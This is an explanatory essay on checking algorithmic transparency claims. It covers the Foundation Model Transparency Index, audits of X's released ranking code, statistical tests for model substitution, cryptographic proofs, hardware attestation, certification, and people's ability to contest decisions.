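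Companies that wrote their own reports averaged 54 points in 2025, while the others averaged 25. Wan and colleagues give two explanations. Companies can supply facts that outsiders could not find, and on 59 percent of the upstream indicators only companies that wrote their own reports earned a point. Companies that decline to write a report may also be more secretive in general. To examine the second explanation, the researchers compared the two groups on six indicators that depend on something already public, such as a change log or downloadable parameters. The companies that wrote reports averaged 4.6 points and the others 3.5.

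That gap is proportionally much smaller than the gap in total scores, which suggests that both explanations are partly right. But 13 companies and six indicators are too few to show how much each explanation contributes. Companies that wrote a report also did not always score higher than those that didn't. Anthropic did not write one but discussed its scores with the researchers, and it scored 46 points, more than Google, Amazon, OpenAI and Meta, all of which wrote reports.

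Public information can be hard to find. For the six companies without reports, the researchers also used an AI agent to look for relevant disclosures. On average, the agent found additional information on 13 indicators per company and the human team on eight, though people still had to check whether the agent's findings were relevant. A shop owner with only an hour to search would find much less than either. Bommasani and colleagues had earlier questioned whether information makes a company transparent if a systematic and laborious search fails to find it.

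Disclosures that differ in quality can also earn the same point. AI21 Labs stated in 2024 that it had trained a model on 768 processors of one type and 2,048 of another. In 2025 it described "about 1,500 processors" of three types, with a rough split between two manufacturers. The second answer is vaguer, but both earned the point. Companies can earn some points by stating that they do not have the information and naming the company that does. This is fairer to developers who depend on suppliers, and readers learn where to ask next, but they still do not have the information.

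A company can also earn a point without behaving well. One that disclosed very low pay for the people who label its data would earn the same point as one that disclosed generous pay. This is appropriate in a measure of disclosure, but it means that a high score is not a sign of responsible behavior.

Wan and colleagues respond to concerns about quality by pointing to their stricter definitions. For instance, a company must now publish the code and prompts to earn a point for an evaluation that outsiders can reproduce. They also gave companies an example of a sufficient answer for every indicator, which they say made the reports more consistent. Almost all of IBM's answers follow the format of the examples. That makes them easier to compare, but part of a high score may come from skill at answering the questionnaire. Neither the format nor the score shows whether the answers are true.

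### Two services with the same score

Midjourney and xAI received the same total but differed on 12 of the 100 indicators, each earning six points that the other did not. Of the two, only Midjourney earned points for disclosing information about how people use its model and what effects it has, and only xAI earned points for computing power and capabilities.

The difference can be much greater when the scores are higher. Suppose an assessor uses ten indicators to compare two feeds, P and Q.

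| Information disclosed | P | Q |
|---|---|---|
| Training data of each predictor | Yes | No |
| Accuracy of each predictor for different groups | Yes | No |
| Signals each predictor uses | Yes | No |
| Known limits of each predictor | Yes | No |
| Order in which the components run | No | Yes |
| Weights in the formula | No | Yes |
| Hand-written rules | No | Yes |
| How often reviewers overrule the classifier | No | Yes |
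| Intended use | Yes | Yes |
| Current version | Yes | Yes |
| Total | 6 | 6 |

If post A had appeared on Q, its author could have discovered that the company had cut the weight of comments. On P, the author could not have seen the change. But a researcher who suspected that the comment-predictor underrated posts by older people could investigate this on P but not on Q. Both feeds scored 6, so neither person could use the scores to work out which feed disclosed what they needed.

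The tie also depends on how the assessor counts the indicators, even when the companies' disclosures stay the same. If a regulator cares most about how the components work together and gives those four indicators two points each, Q wins by 10 to 6. If the assessor instead merges the four into one indicator worth one point, P wins by 6 to 3. In 2025, Wan and colleagues merged some of the Index's indicators and split others, so such choices also affect comparisons between its editions.

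## Checking whether a disclosure is true, complete and current

The two feeds that tied at 6 points could both have earned them through false statements by their companies. A company may have published weights that its feed doesn't use, or left something out.

### Four tests

A disclosure can pass or fail four tests separately. The examples use the short record of the imaginary feed, which describes version 3.8.

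| Test | To pass, a disclosure must | How the record could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | State nothing false about the version it describes | It gives 8 percent as the share of removals that reviewers reverse, but the logs show 3 percent |
| Completeness | Omit nothing material | Every line is true, but a rule that doubles the scores of paying accounts is missing |
| Currency | Cover the newest version | The company releases version 3.9, and the record still describes 3.8 |
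| Running system | Describe the version that produced the result | The record describes 3.8 correctly, but some servers missed the update and still run 3.7 |

Whether an omission is material depends on the reader, as relevance does, so an assessor has to decide whose questions a complete disclosure must answer. The doubling rule is material to the person who wrote post A because it could explain why other people's posts rank higher.

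An outdated record usually fails the running-system test too, as with system cards that nobody has revised since the system changed. But an outdated record can still pass the test for some users. When version 3.9 comes out, for example, the record of version 3.8 still correctly describes the feed of anyone whose server hasn't switched yet.

### X's ranking code

Twitter, now called X, published much of the code behind its For You feed on March 31, 2023. Its owner, Elon Musk, said outsiders could use the code to "determine, with reasonable accuracy, what will probably be shown to users".

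The code contained a formula much like the imaginary feed's. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (Li and Gao, 2026) lists its weights as 13.5 for a reply, 1 for a repost and 0.5 for a like, so a predicted reply counted 27 times as much as a predicted like.

The code also confirmed a suspicion that Twitter favored paying accounts. *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?*, published by CSMaP, a research center at New York University, reports that a subscription could quadruple an author's score among followers and double it among everyone else. Twitter soon deleted some lines that measured how often the feed served posts from particular groups of users, but their removal from the public copy did not show whether the company had stopped measuring this.

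The next big release, in September 2025, added labels from Grok, X's own language model. Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *A Code-Level Audit of X*, found that the formula now had 30 weights, all set to zero in the public code. Those values would give every post the same score, so X must have been using different values.

In January 2026, X published a rewritten system in a separate place. It again withheld the weights, this time "for security reasons", according to Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say*. Ruggero Lazzaroni, a University of Graz researcher who simulates social media platforms, told Engadget that X had released the code without the model needed to run it. In its May 15 release notes, reproduced in xAI's *x-algorithm* (2026), X announced a pipeline that outsiders could run, along with a trained model. The newsletter Machine Learning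 At Scale called that two-layer model a toy. The model X uses is almost certainly far larger.

X released much more on August 13, 2026. Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, reports that the new material included the working weights, the filters, and the code that trains and runs the ranking model. A reply now had a weight of 5, a like 0.5, copying a post's link 20, and reporting a post −234. X's vice president of product, quoted in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*, said people outside the company could run some of the systems, including the ranker.

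| Release | What it added | What was still missing |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Ranking code, formula weights, boosts for paying accounts | Trained models, full list of inputs, data |
| September 2025 | Grok's labels, rebuilt For You pipeline | Trained models, working weights, Grok's prompts |
| January 2026 | Rewritten system around a Grok-based model | Trained model, working weights, training data |
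| May 2026 | Runnable pipeline with a miniature model | Full-size model |
| August 2026 | Working weights, filters, training code | Real user data, with synthetic data in its place |

Some readers of the August release concluded that a single report cancels 468 likes, because dividing the weight for a report (234) by the weight for a like (0.5) gives 468. X explained the next day that the weights apply to predicted probabilities, not to counts, and that on average a report is over a thousand times less likely than a like. If a viewer has a 2 percent chance of liking a post and a 0.002 percent chance of reporting it, the like adds 0.01 to the score and the report subtracts about 0.005. The published weight for a report was accurate, but omitting the typical probabilities misled readers, so the omission was material.

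### Why readers could not confirm that X used the code

X runs one copy of the code on its servers and publishes another on a public website. It could change either copy without changing the other, and readers see only the public one. Bekavac and Mayer note that code releases in general have this limit.

Readers can't check whether X's published code is genuine by reproducing their own feed. They would need the trained model in use, the data X holds about them, and the settings of the experimental group X had put them in. If their ranking differed from the app's, a difference in any of these could be the reason, even if the code were genuine.

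The public copy also fell behind. Musk said in 2023 that X would update the algorithm every 24 to 48 hours, but Bekavac and Mayer count two substantive updates, in July 2023 and September 2025. Hutchinson's (2026) claim in *Elon Musk says he will open-source X codebase* that the company never updated the 2023 code is therefore slightly too harsh. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* had warned at the start that platforms often adjust their weights, so the published ones would stay useful only if Twitter kept them up to date. The weight of a reply fell from 13.5 to 5 between the 2023 and August 2026 publications, but the two sets of figures don't show when.

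In January 2026, Musk promised monthly releases with notes for developers, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops*. If X still changed the algorithm every day or two, the public code would be 15 to 30 updates behind by the next release. Monthly releases would still be much better than what came before. X's Help Center referred readers to the older code even after the rewrite, which is why Bekavac and Mayer audited that version.

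As a remedy, Musk proposed in July 2026 that X publish its entire codebase and invite outside reviewers to confirm that the same code was running. When he repeated the promise on July 25, X had not named any auditors or explained the procedure, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *马斯克推动X全面开源，称“完全透明才能赢得信任”* (2026). Such a review would directly address the running-system test, at least for the day it took place.

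### What researchers established from the code

The September 2025 release has about 615,000 lines, too many to read from start to finish. Bekavac and Mayer began with the part that assembles the For You feed and followed each decision backward to the model, setting or data behind it. They also checked that the feed's main pipeline could actually reach each component. They then sorted the components into four classes:

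- Class I: the logic and its values are both public, as with the rule that drops posts older than 48 hours.
- Class II: the logic is public but X sets the values elsewhere, as with the 30 weights.
- Class III: the code calls an outside service without showing how it works, as with Grok's labels.
- Class IV: only a name is public, as with the table of "evergreen" posts, which get extra routes into people's feeds.

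Bekavac and Mayer identify 13 "dead-ends", points where the system depends on something outside the public code. These include the ranking models, the definitions of Grok's labels and the switches that decide which parts run. The code shows that Grok can label a post as spam and that a filter can then remove it, but not what Grok counts as spam. Bekavac and Mayer also warn about trusting names. In Meta's AI agent Muse, a list of blocked websites called a "safety blocklist" included the BBC and the Associated Press.

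Nearly the whole route of one reply, from a paying author to a reader who doesn't follow them, could be traced. The default settings multiply the reply's score by 0.75 because the author is outside the reader's network, and by 0.75 again because it is a reply, which leaves about 56 percent of the original score. Whether X used those defaults is unknown.

Checking which code was reachable prevented false findings. The release still contained three pipelines from 2023 that the new feed no longer used, with 36 references to settings that the code no longer defined. One of these settings had let verified authors reach people without the usual like or follow from someone in those people's networks. An auditor who searched the files for such rules could have reported a privilege that no longer existed. The old boosts for paying accounts were also gone or inactive, but the ranking model still received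 an author's verification status as an input. That status could raise or lower a score by an amount that nobody outside X can see.

Bekavac and Mayer also used the released code to check one of X's statements. In a comment beside Grok's label for a post's political leaning, X says that the label does not affect recommendations. They found no filter, multiplier or model input that used the label, so the comment appears accurate for the released code. But the system can log how many left-leaning, right-leaning and neutral posts each person sees. That logging is off by default, and the release doesn't show whether X turned it on or what other services do with the counts.

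Li and Gao used the 2023 code to rebuild the ranking system in a simulation. They calibrated it to a collection of posts about the 2024 US election and compared several scoring rules. Among posts with the same total engagement, replies made up 33.0 percent of engagement for posts linking to low-credibility sources and 46.4 percent for posts linking to high-credibility ones. The formula adds up weighted predictions, so many predicted likes can make up for few predicted replies. Changing the weights did little to reduce the extra exposure of low-credibility posts and sometimes increased it. Holding back posts until the system predicted enough replies and quotes reduced that extra exposure across 46 variations of the simulation.

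The result shows what the published formula would do under the simulation's assumptions. Li and Gao had no access to X's production logs, and they assume that the 2023 formula ranked the posts from 2024. By then X might have changed the weights many times. They found that adjusting the weights makes little difference, so such changes would be less serious than a change in how X combined the predictions.

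### Audits from outside

Some auditors record what the service shows people instead of examining its code. They either create test accounts, whose behavior they control, or ask real users to share their feeds.

404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* describes a study that recruited a nationally representative sample of 715 Americans to learn how people's values relate to what they see in their X feeds. X showed more ragebait to self-identified Democrats, though the exact reason is unclear. Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) summarizes the research as evidence that the algorithm treats outrage as interest.

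A study of real accounts can describe what ordinary people see because those accounts have real histories. But the participants differ in many ways, which makes causes hard to isolate. With test accounts, a researcher can change one thing at a time. Bekavac and Mayer cite an audit that used test accounts and found a right-leaning bias in the default feeds of new X users during the 2024 presidential election. That finding may not apply to people who have used X for years.

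Outside audits always examine the running system, so they are useful for refuting a published claim. One such claim is that For You never ranks posts older than 48 hours. If 1 percent of ranked posts broke this rule, a random sample of 300 would have about a 5 percent chance (0.99^300) of including none of them. An auditor who found no old posts in such a sample could be fairly confident that fewer than 1 percent of ranked posts break the rule. The auditor would have to leave out the video carousel, because its code is missing and it may follow other rules.

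Such audits can also expose omissions. The study mentioned earlier tested completeness in this way by comparing advertisements shown to French users with X's public repository.

An outside audit is much less useful for confirming a description of how the system works. Like an end-to-end explanation, it can't show whether a weight or a predictor changed. Its results also depend on the sample. People who agree to share their feeds may differ from those who refuse, and test accounts are informative only if the service treats them like any others.

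### Testing which model a service runs

A company that builds on someone else's model usually uses it through an API, an interface that lets one program send requests to another. The travel company in the earlier example pays for a named model but receives only the answers. The supplier could replace the model with a cheaper one, or with a compressed copy that behaves slightly differently.

A statistical test compares the served model's answers with those of a reference copy. Suppose the genuine model completes a certain sentence with "blue" 60 percent of the time, and a substitute does so 50 percent of the time. In 100 requests, chance typically moves the result by about 5 percentage points, so a result of 50 percent would be suspicious but not conclusive. In 400 requests, chance moves it by about 2.5 points, and the same result would be strong evidence of a substitution.

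A partial substitution is much harder to detect. If the supplier sends one request in ten to the cheaper model, "blue" appears 59 percent of the time. The gap is a tenth as large, so for equally strong evidence the tester needs a hundred times as many requests, 10,000 instead of 100. Using many different prompts and comparing complete answers can reduce the number of requests needed, because the models differ more on some prompts than on others.

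The tester also has to choose prompts that would trigger a switch between models. When Fable 5 routed biology questions to Opus 4.8, a test made up of history questions would have detected only Fable 5.

This method addresses the running-system test for one component. It assumes the reference copy runs with the same instructions and settings, since a different system prompt can change the answers as much as a different model can. Anyone with enough computing power can run the reference for an open-weight model. Only the developer can run it for a closed model, so an outsider must compare today's answers with answers saved earlier. That comparison can show that something has changed and that a model card may be out of date, but not whether the old or new model matches the card, or whether anything in the card is true.

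### What inside access adds

Auditors can conclude more when a company gives them access to more of the system. In the following table, each row from source code to servers includes the access in the rows above it.

| Access | What an auditor can establish | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | How the service behaves | Which component is responsible |
| Source code | Which mechanisms exist and how they connect | Which are active, and how strongly |
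| Production settings | Which mechanisms are on, and with what weights | What the trained models do with their inputs |
| Trained models | How much one input changes a score | Whether the servers use the same copies |
| Logs and servers | What the system did in particular cases | Why the company designed it that way |
| Documents and staff | The reasons for a design, and problems the company knows about | Anything that staff did not record or do not mention |

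The 2025 X release gave auditors part of the second row. Bekavac and Mayer list what else they would need to go further, for example in answering their question about paid verification. With the ranking model, an auditor could score each of a few thousand posts twice, once with the author marked as verified and once without. The average difference would measure how much verification raises or lowers a post's score. Nobody could get that number from the code, and an outside audit could only estimate it by comparing authors who also differ in other ways.

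For components that use language models, auditors also need a record of the model's outputs. X's system generates Grok's labels once per post and stores them. An auditor with full access who runs Grok again on the same post may get a different label, so the auditor needs the stored labels to find out why a filter removed a post last week.

An auditor with inside access can check a disclosure against all four tests. The auditor can use logs to find wrong figures, settings to find undisclosed rules, and the servers to find which version is running and since when. The conclusions hold only for what the auditor examined. For example, the outside testers who could read GPT-6 Astra's reasoning for two days could learn much about the model but little about how a product built on it would behave a month later.

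This kind of access usually requires the company's consent. The Digital Services Act makes an exception for vetted researchers, who may request non-public data they need to study risks on the largest platforms. The law neither mentions nor excludes source code. Bekavac and Mayer present their list of dead ends as questions for such requests.

### Cryptographic commitments and proofs

A company may refuse inside access because it wants to keep its weights secret. Cryptography offers a way to check some claims about them anyway. For the imaginary feed it would work like this:

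1. On March 10, the operator puts the weights of version 3.8, together with a long random number, through a hash function, which turns any file into a short string. It does the same for each trained model and publishes the strings. This is a *commitment*, because the operator can't later swap in other weights that produce the same string.
2. The feed gives post A a score of 0.10, which is what the formula produces with a weight of 1 for comments.
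3. The operator's software generates a *zero-knowledge proof*, a file showing that the committed models and weights turn a particular input into 0.10.
4. Anyone can check the proof against the published strings. They learn that the calculation was correct but nothing else about the weights.

The random number matters because the weights are so simple. Without it, a competitor could hash likely combinations until one matched the published string.

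A valid proof addresses the running-system test for one output, assuming the cryptography is sound, the input is genuine, and the app shows the score the proof covers. The proof would still be valid if the operator gave the like-predictor a false history of the user's likes. To prevent this, the operator would also have to commit to the data as it came in.

Commitments also help show whether a disclosure is current, since a new string shows that something changed and when, though not what changed. A model card can still make false claims about a committed model, but the operator could prove an accuracy claim by running the model on a public set of test questions and proving the results. These methods are weakest on completeness, because a proof would miss a hand-written rule that moves post A down after the formula has run, unless the proof covered every step up to the screen. Such a proof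 can't cover human reviewers' decisions, but the operator can commit to a log of them.

The method also takes far more computing than the calculation it proves, because software has to translate that calculation into a very large number of simple equations and do cryptographic work on all of them. This is a bigger problem for a feed, which runs its models very often. X's system gathered about 1,700 candidate posts for each request. If proving a prediction took 1,000 times as much computing as making it, a figure chosen only for illustration, each refresh of the app would require as much computing to prove the posts' scores as making 1.7 million ordinary predictions.

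Random checks would cost much less. The operator could commit to every result and then prove only the ones an auditor picked afterward. At the same illustrative price, proving one request in 100,000 would add 1 percent to the computing bill. If the operator used different weights for 1 percent of requests, 300 random checks would have a 95 percent chance of catching at least one of those requests, by the same arithmetic as for the 48-hour rule.

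### Attestation by secure hardware

Some processors can run a program in a protected area that the computer's owner is not supposed to be able to read or alter. When the program starts, the processor computes a hash of it and signs the hash with a key that the manufacturer built in. Someone elsewhere can check the signature and compare the hash with that of the published code. This check is called *remote attestation*.

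If X ran its ranking system this way, a reader could learn that the server answering the app had loaded the published program. This would take much less extra computing than a zero-knowledge proof, because the processor runs the program normally and only has to identify it.

For the comparison to work, anyone who compiles the public source code must get a bit-for-bit identical program. The hash must also include the weights, the trained models and the switches. In X's 2025 code, for example, the public program had every weight set to zero and took its real values from elsewhere when it ran, so an attestation of the program alone would have been correct but nearly useless.

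The method addresses the running-system test. It also helps show whether a disclosure is current, because a server that has moved to a new version will report a new hash. It can't show that a written description of the program is accurate or complete. Users have to trust that the manufacturer designed the processor well and protects its keys, and that nobody with physical access to the server has broken the protection. A zero-knowledge proof takes more computation but doesn't require trust in any hardware maker.

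### Who makes the statement, and who chooses the auditor

Outside computing, an attestation is a statement, based on a decision, that specified requirements have been shown to be met. If a company attests to its own product, the statement is a *first-party declaration*. If the issuer is independent of the supplier and has no interest in using the product, it is a *third-party certification*. A check by a customer, such as a newspaper testing a comment classifier before buying it, is a second-party assessment.

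IBM's FactSheets are modeled on a supplier's declaration, and a Meta system card is less formal because it doesn't measure the system against any stated requirements. Nobody outside the supplier has examined the evidence behind a declaration, though it can still be honest and well supported, since the supplier knows the system best and may be liable for false statements.

A certificate adds the decision of an outside certifier, but only on the requirements the certifier assessed. If those requirements called for a company to publish a list of its ranking signals, the certifier could confirm that the list exists without checking it against the code. A reader of a certificate for the imaginary feed would need to know which of the four tests and which version it covers. A certificate for version 3.8 doesn't cover 3.9 unless the certifier also reviews changes.

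A certifier can be independent in this sense and still depend on fees from the companies it certifies. The advantage is that the company that profits from the product also pays for checking it. But the auditor has a reason to be lenient, since a company that dislikes its findings can hire another auditor next year. Under the Digital Services Act, the largest platforms pay for their own independent audits. Bekavac and Mayer cite Meßmer and Degeling's warning that without concrete methods, such audits may turn into "audit-washing". Weak audit measures were also the national regulators' main objection to X's plan to comply with the law.

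The review that Musk promised would give the company even more control. X would invite the reviewers, and under the promise it could also decide what they may examine and for how long. A regulator could instead choose the auditor, set the scope, and recover the cost from the company through a fee. The auditor would then not need to please X to be hired again. The regulator would need enough technical staff to write a good brief and recognize a poor audit.

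University researchers avoid the problem of fees but depend on companies for access. Bekavac and Mayer point out that their audit was possible only because X chose to publish its code. X therefore decided which parts they could check, although it had no say in who checked them.

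## Whether disclosure lets people understand and contest a system

An auditor could confirm every line of the imaginary feed's record, and the person who wrote post A might still get nothing from it. The IEEE draft therefore requires information in a form that is meaningful to its recipient, and EU law promises people "meaningful information" about certain automated decisions. Mei, Saxon and colleagues (2023), in *Users are the North Star for AI Transparency*, point out that legal scholars and engineers have had to guess what the legal phrase means. Their own ideal has three attributes:

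- *User-appropriate* information is "understandable in content, style, and level of detail".
- *User-centered* information is "insightful regarding the behaviors observed by a user" in their own dealings with the system.
- *Honest* information is "true, as comprehensive as necessary, and without intent to deceive".

For the author of post A, the line in the record about comments counting for less does well on all three criteria because it is short, true, and about something the author noticed. The line about data flow is equally true but has little to do with why one post fell.

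The attributes can also conflict. A list of every signal the feed uses would be more comprehensive than a short summary but much harder to understand. Mei and colleagues find a related problem in popular explanation methods. Maps of the inputs that influenced a model can help experts find faults, but Mei and colleagues consider them of "dubious honesty" for ordinary users because the maps don't show causes and can persuade people to trust a system that doesn't deserve it.

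### Testing comprehension

An expert can't tell whether information is understandable just by reading it. Someone has to give it to the intended readers and find out what they can do with it.

Lucic and colleagues designed a study in which all participants perform the same tasks, but only half get an explanation. Possible tasks include *forward simulation* (predicting the output for a given input) and *counterfactual simulation* (working out how a changed input would change the output). Participants who get an explanation also rate their trust before and after the tasks. Lucic and colleagues published the plan without results.

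For the feed, a tester could show people one post that is likely to attract comments and another that is likely to attract likes, and ask which post version 3.8 moved down. Guessing would give the right answer half the time. If 70 percent of people given the record answered correctly, compared with 65 percent of people without it, they would have learned very little from the record.

Post A would have stayed first in version 3.8 if nobody had been likely to hide it, because it would have scored 0.30 against post B's 0.22. An auditor with the weights can work this out, but a reader of the public record can't.

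Testers can also plant errors, such as two posts in a row from one account, which the feed's rule forbids. They need to include correct feeds too, because someone who objected to everything would catch every error without understanding the feed. *Transparency and Accountability* suggests measuring whether users know when to challenge or overturn an automated decision.

The most practical task is to have people write the objection they would send, including who should receive it, which step went wrong and what evidence they have. Someone who could predict the feed perfectly might still fail this task.

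### What the experiments found

*Explanations as mechanisms for supporting algorithmic transparency* (Rader, Cotter and Cho, 2018) used an online experiment to test different ways of explaining Facebook's News Feed. Every explanation made participants more aware of how the feed worked, and helped them judge whether it was biased and whether they could control what they saw. The explanations were less helpful for judging whether the feed's output was correct or its behavior was sensible and consistent.

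One likely reason is that people need a standard, as well as a description, to judge whether a system's output is correct. A person can learn that Facebook favors posts from close friends and still not know whether a cousin's wedding photo should have come before a neighbor's joke. Facebook would also have to say what the order is supposed to achieve.

Trust is an even less reliable sign of understanding. In a field experiment on peer assessment, where students grade each other's work, Kizilcec compared three levels of transparency about the grading algorithm. Students whose grades were lower than they expected trusted the system less, unless they got some explanation of the algorithm. Too much information eroded that trust again. An explanation that restores trust in a fair grade might also restore trust in an unfair one.

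How well people think they understand a system can also differ from how well they actually understand it. In an online experiment on a university admissions algorithm, explanations that showed its inner workings improved participants' measured understanding but not their self-reported understanding. Interactive explanations, which let people explore how the algorithm behaved, improved both. That result supports the interactive walkthrough in Procope and colleagues' original system card over the fixed text that Meta later published.

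Two studies from 2025 let people try new interfaces for recommender systems. In one of them, *Rethinking User Empowerment in AI Recommender System* (2025), participants compared the services they already used with a prototype that explained recommendations and offered more settings. Their average rating rose from 2.95 to 4.63 for transparency and from 2.77 to 4.51 for control. The reported statistics for transparency are consistent with a sample of 19 people who all rated the prototype higher. Both increases are large, but they measure how people felt. Molavi Vasse'i and McCrosky (2023), in *AI Transparency in Practice*, warn that badly delivered transparency can create an illusion of meaningful control, and a survey of feelings would not detect one.

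*Bonsai* (2025) provides somewhat better evidence of understanding. Participants built feeds by describing what they wanted to see in ordinary language. Afterward, they could explain how the software had turned their request into sources, preferences and a ranking. But they were unsure how a particular instruction would change the result, and they wanted more detail before they trusted the tool to follow their instructions faithfully.

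On commercial platforms, people usually have much less information. *Behind the Feed* (2026) notes that users form "folk theories" of how a feed works from experience and from small signals in the interface. It classifies these signals by where they appear, how much effort they take to use, how specific they are and whether they let the user act. It does not assess whether the signals are true, and users generally cannot check this either.

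### What a person needs in order to object

*Contestability* is the possibility of challenging a decision. *Two Means to an End Goal* (2025), a paper on AI in the public sector, lists ways to do this, including controlling the input data, asking for a decision to be revised, and auditing the system. It says policymakers expect explanations to make challenges possible, but legal texts do not specify whether an explanation should cover the model in general or one decision, or whether it should come before or after the decision. According to *The explanation dialogues* (2025), a study of expert views on the GDPR, people need to know both how the model works and why it reached the decision in their case.

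An explanation can tell people how to get a better result without giving them grounds to object to the decision. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) gives the example of someone who could contest a refused loan because the lender had counted their neighborhood's high default rate against them. If the lender tells this person only that paying off another loan would reverse the decision, the advice may be correct, but the person never learns that their neighborhood was a factor. The paper finds that counterfactual explanations, LIME and a similar method called Anchors are all of limited value for contesting decisions. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) recounts a broader criticism by Taylor, who argues that explanations of algorithms can miss the context of a case or the factors that made the difference.

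To appeal a decision, people also need the data that the system used, which no explanation method produces. *Transparency and Accountability* suggests showing them this data so that they can correct mistakes and point out missing information.

If the classifier wrongly rated post A as borderline, a reviewer can read the post, compare it with the rules and correct the rating. But if the post fell in the ranking because the company cut the weight of comments, the system worked as intended and the reviewer has nothing to correct. The person who wrote it would have to argue that the company should not have made the change, and a button for requesting a review would not help them do that.

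*Shaping Our Tools* (Werbach, 2020) concludes that designers should make systems contestable instead of relying on transparency or explanation. People subject to a decision would then have a way to engage with it and challenge it. This requires somebody to answer the challenge, which publishing information cannot guarantee.

### Seeing, knowing and having power

Ananny and Crawford (2018), in *Seeing without knowing*, make the best-known case against relying on disclosure. They trace calls for transparency to a chain of assumptions, in which observing a system gives insight, insight gives knowledge, and knowledge makes it possible to govern the system and hold it accountable. They list ten limits of this ideal. Their main argument comes down to four steps:

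1. Seeing the parts of a system is not the same as understanding how it behaves.
2. An algorithmic system includes people, institutions and habits as well as code, and it keeps changing, so a view into one part at one moment does not show the whole.
3. Knowledge makes nobody answerable unless someone has the power to act on it.
4. Transparency alone therefore cannot make a system accountable.

To support the claim about seeing and understanding, Ananny and Crawford cite Google's photo app, which labeled Black people as gorillas. The engineers had full access to the system and still could not say exactly where the problem was. Ananny and Crawford think people come to understand complex systems by interacting with them. But disclosure can include something to interact with, and the admissions experiment suggests that this works. Ananny and Crawford also accept that looking inside a system can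 provide insight, and that access to code may be necessary.

Ananny and Crawford's point about the whole system supports documenting rules and reviewers along with models. Version numbers and logs also partly address constant change. But Ananny and Crawford count relationships that no operator controls as part of the system. If creators start soliciting comments, for example, the feed changes even though the company has changed nothing. A company could report such effects after measuring them, but it couldn't describe them in advance as it can a formula.

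The claim about power is the hardest to answer. Ananny and Crawford cite the data broker industry, which trades in personal information and has so far withstood calls for transparency, partly because nobody can easily trace a piece of data to its source once brokers have begun to trade it. Disclosure can work against accountability, for instance when an organization releases so many records that the important ones are hard to find. Disclosure also leaves individuals to find and interpret the information themselves.

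Kemper and Kolkman (2019) argue in *Transparent to whom?* that there is no algorithmic accountability without a critical audience. Pamuk adds in *Beyond Transparency* that disclosure can create new inequalities of power, because the public has to rely on experts to interpret what is disclosed, and these experts often work for the companies that build the systems.

Pamuk's example is a tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, that estimates the risk of maltreatment for children reported to the authorities. The county published much of its data and its methods, and commissioned outside evaluations. The tool's designers reported that it reduced racial bias. Other researchers found racial disparities in its predictions, and found that staff had reduced these disparities by mistrusting its recommendations. The dispute stayed among experts, and county officials never publicly defended their choices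 to the families most affected.

In the same case, the county's openness gave outside researchers much more to work with, and without it the designers' account might have gone unchallenged. Pamuk agrees that people need the right kind of explanation before they can organize around a shared grievance. Disclosure can help in these ways even if transparency alone is insufficient.

The European Commission was able to act on researchers' findings and fine X because the Digital Services Act authorizes it to impose penalties. The same findings would have had less effect in a country without such a law.

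### Documenting the reasons for a design

Even if the author of post A understands exactly how the feed works and has someone to complain to, they still need to know why the company thought the change was right. A description of the formula does not explain this.

In *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*, Selbst and Barocas (2018) separate two problems that people often confuse. A model is *inscrutable* if people can't follow its rules even when they can inspect them. It is *nonintuitive* if people can follow the rules but can't see why they make sense. Explanation methods deal with inscrutability. When a rule is strange, people fall back on intuition to judge it, but intuition is a poor guide to patterns no human would have thought of.

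Selbst and Barocas want developers to document three things: the values and constraints behind the project, how these shaped the model, and how the model's output affects the final decision. In their credit scoring example, a lender that wants to avoid losses may train a model to predict default, while one that wants to maximize profit may train it to predict expected profit per applicant. Lenders can also use the same prediction differently. One might reject everyone with a predicted chance of default above 50 percent, while a credit union might have a loan officer review everyone between 40 and 60 percent. A predatory lender could use the prediction to find people who would accept an excessive interest rate, and people could condemn that practice without understanding the model.

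They also imagine a lender that uses social media data to predict default and rejects Black applicants more often than others. In court, an engineer can't say why the social media data should matter, only that it improves the predictions. But the engineer's records might show that the team had tested the model without this data and found a wider racial gap in rejections. That would be a reason to use the data even though its link to default remains unexplained.

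A company can, however, invent a good reason afterward. Reasons are also harder to check than facts, because nobody can run an experiment to find out what a manager was thinking. Facebook's "why am I seeing this?" explanations, by contrast, could be tested. Privacy International's summary, *Investigating Ad Transparency Mechanisms in Social Media*, describes researchers who ran controlled advertising campaigns and found that the explanations were often incomplete and sometimes misleading.

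Selbst and Barocas warn that an engineer could claim that people with poor credit tend to have friends with poor credit, while knowing that this story might have little to do with how the model works. They propose requiring records of the options that developers considered and rejected, and opening these records to scrutiny through public impact statements or lawsuits, in which lawyers can question the developers.

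Some of the reasons a developer gives for a system's design are easier to check than others. If a lender says that using social media data narrowed the racial gap, an expert can train the model with and without the data and compare the results. It is harder to check a claim that a fairer alternative would have cost too much, because the estimate probably comes from the lender. Developers who expect a lawsuit may also write their records with a judge in mind.

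An outsider can sometimes compare a system's stated purpose with what it optimizes. Molavi Vasse'i and McCrosky asked people who build AI systems whether the two matched. Of the 25 who answered, 68 percent said yes, and the rest saw a difference or doubted that the measure was appropriate. The respondents were few and already worked on transparency, so the share may differ elsewhere. But the doubts came from insiders, and an auditor with access to the system's objective could investigate them.

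### Justifying a system to the public

Pamuk wants governments to justify their systems to citizens as well as to courts and experts. In a *system-level justification*, a government defends the whole arrangement of data, algorithm, decision rule, staff and outcomes. It explains why officials chose the system's goal, how well they trained the system to pursue it, and who gains and loses as a result.

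In March 2025, the US government announced that it would use AI to search foreign students' social media accounts for support of designated terrorist groups, and revoke the visas of students it identified. Pamuk considers what a student would learn from different kinds of explanation. A counterfactual explanation might name phrases the student should have avoided, which would pressure other students to censor themselves. A technical account might list the phrases that counted most, without establishing whether they were reasonable signs of support for terrorism. A justification would have to cover how officials defined such support, whose posts they used as examples, whether the system affected some nationalities more than others, and how officials weighed wrongly revoking a visa against missing a sympathizer.

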